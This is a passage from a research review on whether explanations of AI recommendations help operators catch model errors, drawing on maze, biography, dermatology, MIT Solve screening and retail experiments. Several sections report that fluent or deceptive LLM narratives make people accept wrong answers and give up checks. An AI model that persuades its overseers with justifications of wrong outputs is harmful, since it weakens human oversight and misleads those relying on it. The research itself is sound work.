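p × q × b > c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal this, b is what avoiding the mistake is worth to the operator, and c is the effort of checking.

Suppose one recommendation in five is wrong, a check always reveals the mistake, and avoiding a mistake is worth 150 seconds of effort to the operator. A check is then worth up to 0.2 × 1 × 150 = 30 seconds. If the only way to check is to do the whole task, which takes 90 seconds, the operator accepts the recommendation without checking. An explanation changes that decision if it cuts the check to 15 seconds, but not if it takes 80 seconds to follow. If the whole task takes only 10 seconds, the operator will check with or without an explanation.

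The inequality also implies that checks must get faster as models get more accurate. At the factory model's error rate of 2.5 percent, a check in this example would be worthwhile only if it took less than 4 seconds. Glancing at a coloured spot might be quick enough, but reading a paragraph wouldn't be.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80 percent of the mazes, about as often as people working alone. The explanation was the AI's route through the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

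In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the model's suggestion alone or the suggestion with the route highlighted on the maze. Without the route, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). On hard mazes (50 by 50), showing the route reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 (95 percent interval 0.89 to 2.76) on a regression scale where 0 means no effect. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes, but the estimate there was 0.92 and the interval included zero.

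On easy mazes the estimate was 0.16 (interval −1.68 to 2.17). This fits the prediction that explanations make no difference when the task is easy, but the experiment could not exclude an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. The evidence that explanations help with laborious tasks is much stronger than the evidence that they have no effect on easy ones.

In the second experiment, a new group of 170 people read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. On both medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route highlighted, and did no better than people with no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlights, so the difference came from their being harder to use.

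The third experiment made errors obvious by turning the route blue where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version, and each received just three wrong suggestions. In the fourth experiment, highlights again reduced overreliance on hard mazes, as did a larger bonus for right answers.

The fifth experiment measured how much people valued an explanation by letting them give up part of their pay for one. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations more where the account predicts that explanations save more effort.

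These experiments show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Every wrong suggestion came with a route that crossed a wall, which proved that the suggestion was unsupported. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values give people only a rough idea of a model's behaviour and don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right.

They also report cutting short two earlier experiments, which used questions about Wikipedia passages, because explanations did not seem to have a large effect. They suspect that even the long passages were too easy to skim, and many participants did describe skimming. This is plausible, but researchers who don't measure a task's effort beforehand can easily make a cost-benefit account fit a failed experiment afterward.

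### Whether a check can settle the question

An easy check is useless if it seldom reveals a mistake. The central claim of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) is that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For this purpose, it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning. A highlighted route through a maze is useful even if the software found the exit in some other way, because anyone can follow the route and see whether it works.

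Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier experimental tasks by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tasks where they did, including the mazes and several question-answering tasks where the explanation contained evidence for the answer, people with AI support outperformed both the AI and people working alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, people with AI support did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results had been published, so it isn't an independent test.

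The theory distinguishes between heatmaps and score breakdowns, while the general argument for explanations treats them alike. When a heatmap marks a spot on a circuit board, the worker can tell by looking whether a component is missing or the software has reacted to a speck of dust. When a score breakdown attributes most of a fraud score to a new delivery address, the analyst can confirm that the address is new. But honest customers also move house and send presents, so the analyst still doesn't know whether this purchase is fraudulent.

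A breakdown can reveal some errors, such as a mistyped age or a large weight on an input that cannot matter. Fok and Weld accept that such an obvious mismatch lets a person disregard the recommendation. The benefit depends on what share of the model's errors the breakdown reveals. In the example above, a check is worth 30 seconds if it reveals every mistake, but only 3 seconds if it reveals one in ten, which is less time than most breakdowns take to read.

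Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested how the difficulty of a decision affects whether explanations help people catch a model's errors. They asked 200 people online to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and about half also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted in the text. The study focused on 14 biographies that the model got wrong.

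The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI support:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. If everyone chooses the same profession, the difficulty is 0. If people spread themselves evenly over the five options, a is 0.2 and the difficulty is 1. A biography on which 84 percent agree scores 0.2, which counts as easy, and one on which 52 percent agree scores 0.6, which counts as hard.

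On easy biographies, people shown highlighted words accepted fewer of the wrong predictions than people without them. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more. The change with difficulty only narrowly reached statistical significance (p = 0.039). When Zhang and colleagues divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and compared each with people's unaided answers, they found no significant difference between the displays with and without highlights in any group. They had also expected explanations to have no effect on easy decisions, so the result is a promising surprise that needs to be replicated.

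The biography result seems to contradict the maze experiments, where explanations helped only with the hard version, but the two teams mean different things by difficulty. A large maze takes a lot of work but has one clear answer, which a person can recognise once they see the route. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits several professions. Highlighted words cannot help the reader choose between them, because the reader doesn't know what the right answer would look like. Together, the experiments suggest that explanations help most when an answer takes a lot of work to find but is easy to recognise.

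Zhang and colleagues suggest using score breakdowns where people supervise large numbers of easy automated decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. Many operators mostly handle harder cases. The online retailer's fraud analysts, for example, mostly see ambiguous purchases and few of the easy ones in which a breakdown would be most likely to expose an error.

### Similar cases and operators' own knowledge

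An operator can also judge a recommendation by how the model did on similar cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared example-based explanations with feature-based ones, such as score breakdowns and highlighted words. The example-based explanations showed the two most similar cases from the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, thought aloud as they worked. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed professions from biographies.

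| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With example-based explanations | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Model alone on the same cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |

When the model was wrong, participants were less accurate with feature-based explanations than they had been without AI, and about as accurate with example-based ones. Chen and colleagues describe three ways participants came to override a prediction. Some already had a strong opinion about the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored the model. Some disagreed with the weight the explanation gave a feature. Others noticed signs that the model was unreliable on that kind of case.

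Feature-based explanations could get in the way of the first route. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less", and another scanned the colours instead of reading the biography. Example-based explanations, which showed two similar cases, left participants freer to form their own opinion first and gave much clearer signs of unreliability. In 38 decisions with these explanations, the model was wrong and the participant had been right without AI. Participants gave the right answer in 13 of the 15 decisions where the model had also been wrong on both similar cases, but in only 11 of the other 23.

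The examples worked partly as a small track record of the model, which differs from the mechanism supporters of explanations usually describe. Participants learned where the model tended to fail, whether or not they understood its reasons. The true answers for similar cases also gave participants new evidence about the case they were judging.

The numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues call them exploratory. The study had no recommendation-only condition, and participants had already seen each case once before they got AI support. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more reliable than the comparison with unaided work, because participants used both kinds and the researchers varied the order.

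Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found the reverse in a larger experiment that did include a recommendation-only condition. They randomly assigned 274 people to one of four displays and asked them to identify birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. When people had been right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 88.8 percent of the time with no explanation, 83.7 percent with feature-based explanations, 79.3 percent with similar photographs and 72.7 percent with both. None of the explanations raised final accuracy above the 66.9 percent that people reached with the advice alone.

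The content of the examples may account for the disagreement. Casolin and colleagues left out the species names and the AI's earlier predictions so that the examples would contain no more information than the feature-based explanations. Their participants saw two similar-looking birds but could not tell whether the AI had identified them correctly. Without that information, the resemblance may just make the AI's advice look better founded. The tasks and participants also differed, so this remains a guess until someone tests the same examples with and without true answers. Either way, an organisation that shows operators similar past cases would be wise to include their outcomes.

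### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence so far predates 2025, and later experiments offer partial support at best. The closest to a replication with professionals is Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, in which 76 dermatologists each judged whether 16 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The explanations marked regions of the image and named the features that dermatologists look for, so a doctor could check whether each feature was there.

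The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9 percent with the prediction alone and 82.7 percent with the explanation added, a statistically significant gain. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But they always saw the explanations on images they had already judged, so some of the gain may come from a second look. As with the radiologists, the gain could also come from accepting more correct predictions rather than catching more errors.

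Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, avoided the order problem by randomly assigning 4,302 online participants to receive no AI help, a prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. The participants classified written radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. This fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them against a text. But the participants were lay readers, and their task was far simpler than a radiologist's.

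Other positive results are weaker. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with heatmaps, but they had already read the same scans without them. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports that explanations moved the confidence of clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes in the right direction. Their confidence fell by 0.154 after wrong predictions with explanations, compared with 0.056 without them, but the margins of error were too large for a firm conclusion.

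Developers cannot rely on users' impressions to tell whether a display saves time on checking. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings rated explained predictions as easier to validate than unexplained ones (8.8 against 7.8), but the phases with explanations took about twice as long on average. The cost-benefit account depends on the effort that people expect, so they may still be more willing to check when checking feels easy, even if it takes more staff time.

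To help operators catch errors, a heatmap must also point to the right place. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that, across four systems that classify growths in the bowel, accuracy was higher when more of the heatmap lay on the growth. A doctor who can see the growth could therefore treat a heatmap that lies elsewhere as a warning that the classification may be wrong. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) recommends that factories test heatmaps before relying on them, for example by checking whether they identify influential regions better than random maps do.

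*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, systematically reviewing 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar displays often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Explanations based on similar cases or recognisable medical concepts had better results in several studies, including on objective measures. Although the review describes the evidence as methodologically fragile, the findings fit the narrower version of the view, that an explanation helps operators catch errors if it includes something they can recognise as right or wrong.

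## The view that explanations raise acceptance even when the model is wrong

Operators may take an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, without checking whether the reasons fit the case. If so, explanations make them more willing to accept every recommendation, right or wrong. They then make fewer overrides, both correct and wrong, so the error detection rate falls. In signal detection terms, the criterion for overriding rises while sensitivity stays the same or gets worse.

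The radiologists in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues largely behaved this way when they saw heatmaps. Vasconcelos and colleagues would attribute such results to the effort of checking, which an explanation sometimes fails to reduce. Supporters of the view described here go further and hold that the explanation itself can stop operators from wanting to check.

### Origins of the view

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that explanations had improved decisions mainly in experiments where the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their results. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, who judged whether beer and book reviews were favourable and answered law school admission test questions. The AI's advice made people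 more accurate. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) offers a psychological reason based on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions with quick mental shortcuts and only occasionally with slow, deliberate reasoning. One such shortcut would be to assume that a system that can give reasons is probably competent. Someone who takes this shortcut only needs to notice that there is an explanation and can ignore its content.

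Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a more severe test, which included deliberately biased models, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0 percent. A standard model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps added. Biased models lowered it from the unaided level by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps.

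The heatmaps did not help clinicians recognize that a model was biased. Clinicians using the biased models were slightly more accurate with heatmaps than without, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This result counts against the hope that explanations protect operators from bad models, but it does not support the stronger claim that explanations make operators more gullible.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

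Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested narrative explanations at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds ventures tackling social problems. They have presented the experiment in versions dated 2024, 2025 and 2026. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports the newest conclusion, which is that recommendations without an explanation improved decision quality, while those with a narrative did not, even though people followed them more. Narratives also led people to reject more proposals that a panel of experts would have kept.

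The task was a real one at MIT Solve, which received over 2,200 applications in 2024 and whose staff usually reject about half in a first screening. The 2024 version of *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, lists five criteria that a proposal must meet. Screeners regard three as matters of fact, namely whether the proposal has reached at least the prototype stage, addresses the competition's question, and uses technology. They regard the other two as matters of judgement, namely whether it is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

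The researchers picked 48 proposals at random from the 531 entries in a competition on health equity. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, assessed each proposal against each criterion, estimated its percentage chance of passing and wrote a rationale of about 200 words. If any percentage was below 75, the recommendation was to reject. Under this rule, GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48.

The 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions. Only 72 of the screeners were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, 113 were business undergraduates, and 43 were from a leadership programme for students and recent graduates, though Wright calls the group experienced evaluators. Each person worked in two of three conditions, in random order: without AI recommendations, with a pass-or-reject recommendation on each criterion, or with the recommendations and their rationales. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half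 minutes for each proposal.

Without seeing GPT-4's recommendations, screeners agreed with them 54 percent of the time. Agreement was 73 percent in the recommendation-only condition and 75 percent with narratives. The bare recommendation therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise, and narratives lowered the override rate only from 27 to 25 percent. The effect of the narratives is much larger in one kind of case, as the pass rates that Lane and colleagues give for each kind of recommendation make clear:

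| Share of screeners who agreed with GPT-4 | No AI | Recommendation only | With narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting on a factual criterion | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting on a judgement criterion | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a judgement criterion, screeners who saw narratives agreed with the rejection about 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.006). On factual criteria, screeners who saw narratives agreed slightly less often, but the difference was well within chance. Experts and students did not clearly differ in how they responded to the AI.

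Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation helps only as far as it lets people verify the answer fits this pattern. A screener who reads that a venture has no prototype can look for one in the application. If GPT-4's rationale is that the proposal isn't good enough, the screener has nothing definite to look for, and a fluent paragraph can sway the decision. In the 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues found that screeners agreed with the model more when its narratives were more persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Consistency is a poor reason to agree, because the same model wrote all of the rationales for a proposal.

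### What the mouse clicks can tell

The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for everyone except the 20 internal staff, as a rough measure of how closely people examined a proposal. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion, screeners who saw narratives were more likely to override it if they clicked more. Each 2.7-fold increase in clicks (one unit on the natural log scale) went with 33 percent higher odds of passing the proposal, relative to the trend among screeners without AI.

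The link between clicks and overrides was different for judgement criteria. Screeners who had only the recommendation were more likely to accept a rejection the more they clicked, while those with narratives showed no clear trend. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners who see only a rejection search the proposal to find out what is wrong with it, while those with a narrative don't need to look because the narrative explains the problem.

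In the 2026 version they state this more firmly. Wright quotes them as finding that narratives suppress "productive overrides", meaning overrides that correct a mistake, because persuasive text replaces independent checks. The clicks alone are weak evidence for this, because nobody assigned screeners to click more or less, and one who already disagrees with a rejection may click around to find support for passing the proposal. The total number of clicks differed only slightly between conditions (p = 0.090), and decision times did not differ.

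### Did narratives make the decisions worse?

Results for decision quality differ across the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of the study by Lane and colleagues. In the 2024 version, a supplementary analysis used outside judges' ratings of the proposals, and screeners with bare recommendations selected better proposals than both of the other groups. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and narratives brought no improvement over bare recommendations. In the 2026 version, only the bare recommendations improved decisions.

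The result for screeners with narratives compared with screeners without AI changed between versions, so it remains unsettled. In all three versions, narratives failed to improve on recommendations alone. This second comparison isolates the effect of an explanation, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on which version is right.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a consultancy's account of the newest version, adds that the standard of quality was the opinion of four human experts. By that standard, narratives substantially increased wrong rejections, but screeners also let through fewer weak proposals. The narratives made screeners stricter, which matches the 2024 pass rates of 68 percent without AI, 62 percent with recommendations and 57 percent with narratives.

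Whether greater strictness is harmful depends on what happens after screening. At MIT Solve, wrong rejections are the more serious mistake, because outside judges and a final panel can still reject a weak proposal that passes, but a promising one that fails is out of the competition. An organisation that screens for fraud or defects might consider wrong acceptances worse. The benchmark measures agreement with four expert judges rather than the ventures' later results, and those experts can be wrong about which ventures will succeed.

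### More persuasive wording

If narratives work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should have a larger effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this on 320 people online in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants used a short table of facts to judge either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a school pupil had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the task and the instructions. One group saw only the prediction, while the other three also saw a narrative in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

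Participants followed the AI most often when its prediction came with a neutral narrative, significantly more often than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive narratives was not statistically significant. Extremely persuasive narratives raised it less, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that persuasive wording would lower it.

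In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the gap was widest in the group that saw only the prediction. With narratives, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

Suppose the model is right 70 percent of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong predictions by 5 percentage points. Over 100 decisions, people gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 1.5, so accuracy rises by 2 points. For accuracy to stay the same, as it appeared to in the experiment, acceptance of wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. But with 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 2-point change, so its results can't show how much judgement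 people lost.

Two other results suggest the same thing but are not conclusive. With the prediction alone, 30 percent of participants were more accurate than the AI, and with neutral narratives 31 percent were, compared with 23 and 24 percent with the two persuasive kinds. This difference could be due to chance. Participants also took longest to answer after extremely persuasive narratives. Timing began only after the full text had appeared, so this delay was in addition to the time they had already spent reading.

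In experiments by Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus, people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5 percent when it gave its estimated chance of being right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The researchers first titled their paper "The Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they replaced the title, dropped the word "persuasion" from the text and reported that the differences in error detection between four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = .055).

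Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that explanations do harm, because it could come entirely from the usefulness of the probability. People can use a low probability to spot answers they should doubt, which they can't do with a bare recommendation.

False reasoning can also persuade people. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which a language model's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. Designers of a screening tool don't intend to deceive its operators, but a model that has to justify a wrong answer can similarly produce a well-argued case for it.

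Experts may adopt a model's arguments as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent. The specialists faced four choices between two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which method the agent would argue for each time. They chose the agent's method 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When the researchers later asked for reasons, 77 percent repeated the agent's points, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

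This experiment had no group that received the agent's preference without its arguments, so it cannot show how much the arguments added. It also didn't measure overreliance in the strict sense, because neither choice was wrong. It is relevant to organisations that require operators to record why they accepted a recommendation, because operators may give the model's reasons as their own.

### Laypeople and physicians judging skin conditions

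*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, half of them melanomas, and judged each image twice, once with the AI's help and once without. The AI was right on 10 of the 12.

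Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and confidence. The other three added either a heatmap, similar images, or a narrative by GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from decisions without the AI to decisions with it.

| | Prediction only | Heatmap | Similar images | Narrative |
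|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Every type of explanation increased both the accuracy people gained from right predictions and the accuracy they lost to wrong ones, which is consistent with the view. Only narratives differed clearly from showing the prediction alone, and even the extra loss they caused was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035). Because the task had two possible answers, these changes in accuracy are also changes in acceptance. Compared with the prediction alone, narratives raised acceptance of right predictions by 4.8 points and of wrong predictions by 6.5.

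The design of the displays helps explain why they made people more likely to agree with the AI. The similar images all carried the same diagnosis as the prediction, so they could only support it. GPT-4V likewise had to give reasons for whatever the AI had predicted. In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the narrative cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Dermatologists do look for this warning sign, and a layperson could not know that it was misleading here. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it more often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly visible in the photograph.

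Poor narratives could also be convincing. When the AI was right, laypeople gained more from the narratives than from heatmaps or similar images, even when three dermatologists had rated the explanations as low in quality. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT IMES, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. For each image, they typed in up to three possible diagnoses, which the software could autocomplete from a list of 445 conditions. The AI was right on about 79 percent of images. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time without the AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with it.

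Narratives did not increase the benefit for these physicians. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a gain of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a narrative, a difference that was not statistically significant. With narratives, the physicians' confidence did more closely match whether they were right. Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resisted the AI's errors, while laypeople followed them.

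Accuracy is a weak test of whether the physicians resisted the AI's wrong advice. They missed the diagnosis in almost nine cases out of ten, so bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy. They could have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, and their accuracy would have stayed the same. Counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong answer would be a better test. The two groups also did different tasks, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so expertise isn't the only possible reason for the contrast.

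In both groups, people who saw the AI's suggestion before making up their own minds did worse on the images it got wrong than people who decided first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports the resulting advice to make users commit to an initial diagnosis before they see the AI's output.

### When an explanation arouses suspicion

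Explanations don't always raise acceptance, and their effect may depend on whether the reasons look respectable. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Participants read short biographies, saw an AI's prediction of whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and decided whether to override it. The explanations highlighted job-related words such as "research" or "schools" for some participants and gendered words such as "he" and "she" for others.

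*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than those they made after seeing job-related words. The explanation changed how much people trusted the AI without helping them tell its right predictions from its wrong ones.

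Schoeffer and colleagues also found that the overrides affected fairness. Gendered highlights led people to reject predictions that matched stereotypes, such as a woman classed as a teacher. Job-related highlights made people more willing to accept such predictions, including wrong ones. A model can pick up gender from words that look relevant to the job, so an explanation without gendered words doesn't prove that the model ignores gender. An organisation that removes gendered words from the display without changing the model would probably get fewer overrides but just as many biased recommendations.

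Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found a similar response in a lending experiment, where people overrode the AI's most profitable recommendations more often when explanations showed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. Such an override might be right on ethical or legal grounds even if it loses money, so it is not necessarily an error.

Both experiments suggest a broader version of the view, that explanations make people generally more willing to accept a model's output if the reasons look sensible and less willing if they look improper. Most explanations look sensible, especially when a language model writes them, so they usually raise acceptance. However, the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues found no consistent shift.

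### When more acceptance is a gain

Defenders of explanations can reply that higher acceptance is no fault if the model is better at the task than the operator. Let a be the model's accuracy on the cases that operators see. On yes-or-no decisions, the effect of an explanation is then

change in accuracy = a × R − (1 − a) × W

where R is the rise in acceptance of right recommendations and W is the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. If the two rise equally, accuracy improves whenever the model is right more than half the time. If wrong recommendations gain more acceptance than right ones, the model has to be more accurate for the explanation to pay off.

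The reply holds for the laypeople judging moles. They were right 69.7 percent of the time without help, and the AI was right on 83.3 percent of images. Compared with the prediction alone, narratives raised people's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, a net gain of 2.9 points (0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5). If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, narratives would still raise accuracy as long as the AI was right on more than about 58 percent of images.

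Over 1,000 such images, people shown narratives would make about 40 fewer wrong overrides but accept about 11 more of the AI's errors. The narratives would do more harm than good if an accepted error were more than 3.7 times as harmful as a wrong override. A missed melanoma can easily be that much more harmful than an unnecessary visit to a doctor, though some of the AI's errors are false alarms.

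Greater acceptance improves accuracy only if the model is right more often than the operator in the cases where the explanation changes the decision. The model's overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an operator disagrees with a model on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and would override it in all 200. If the model is right in 130 of them, it is 6 percentage points more accurate than the operator. An explanation that removes 100 of these overrides at random would prevent 65 mistakes and let 35 errors through, raising accuracy by 3 points. But the overrides that operators give up may not be typical. If the model was wrong in 60 of those 100 cases, accuracy would fall by 2 points.

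Something like this may have happened at MIT Solve. The recommendation alone had already brought screeners much closer to GPT-4, and their decisions improved. Narratives increased agreement further, mostly on rejections based on judgement criteria, where screeners without AI had agreed with GPT-4 only 24 percent of the time. If GPT-4 was less reliable on those criteria than on the factual ones, the extra agreement would have added the wrong rejections the researchers found.

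An organisation can also overestimate its model's advantage by counting cases that operators never see. A fraud model that is right on 98 percent of all purchases could be no better than an analyst on the doubtful ones, and only those matter for this argument.

The advantage may not last. In a hypothetical case, an explanation raises acceptance of correct recommendations from 90 to 95 percent and acceptance of wrong ones from 40 to 60 percent.

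| Model accuracy | Change in final accuracy | Uncaught errors per 1,000 cases, without explanation | Uncaught errors per 1,000 cases, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +2.5 points | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 0 | 80 | 120 |
| 70% | −2.5 points | 120 | 180 |

An explanation that helps when the organisation introduces the tool becomes harmful if the model's accuracy drops below 80 percent, for example because fraudsters change their methods. Operators who override fewer errors also give the organisation fewer signs that accuracy has dropped.

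If the only benefit of explanations is that operators override the model less often, the organisation could gain more by removing the operators. In the skin study, laypeople given narratives were about 77 percent accurate, below the AI's 83 percent. Organisations usually keep a person in the process to catch the model's errors, and on this evidence a persuasive explanation makes that person worse at catching them.

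The uncaught errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Different operators tend to make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one wrongly refuses might succeed with another. A model that is wrong about a certain kind of applicant makes the same error every time, and if its explanations persuade all the operators, none of them will correct it.

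## The view that understandable models are overruled too often

Some researchers worry that operators who can follow a model's reasoning override it too readily, because they can nearly always find something to object to and many of their objections are mistaken. On this view, explanations and readable models raise the override rate, and most of the extra overrides reject correct recommendations. The danger is then underreliance, the opposite of the uncritical acceptance that narratives can produce. In signal detection terms, the operators' criterion for overriding falls while their sensitivity stays the same.

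### Stock allocation at Tapestry

The main workplace evidence comes from a field experiment that DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran at a fashion company and reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. The company was Tapestry, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. If a store gets too few, it runs out and loses sales.

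For half of the decisions, allocators received a recommendation based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, a calculation anyone can follow. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, weekly sales of 10, 6 and 5 bags give a recommendation of about 8. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data, along with information such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could not trace how this model calculated its recommendations.

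Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement. When demand seemed highly uncertain, allocators accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and got better results. Brown reports that with the moving average, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue, but gives no figures for these differences.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, of whom ten made allocation decisions, two were managers and two had developed the algorithms. The interviews suggested a habit the researchers call overconfident troubleshooting, in which a person rejects a readable model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the processes behind it.

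Allocators often made up a story connecting the understandable model's inputs to its output, then overruled the model because of that story. The opaque model gave them no basis for such a story. Suppose the moving average recommends eight bags after the store sold ten in a week. An allocator might decide that the busy week was a fluke and send four. That could be right, but an allocator can invent a similar story for almost any recommendation.

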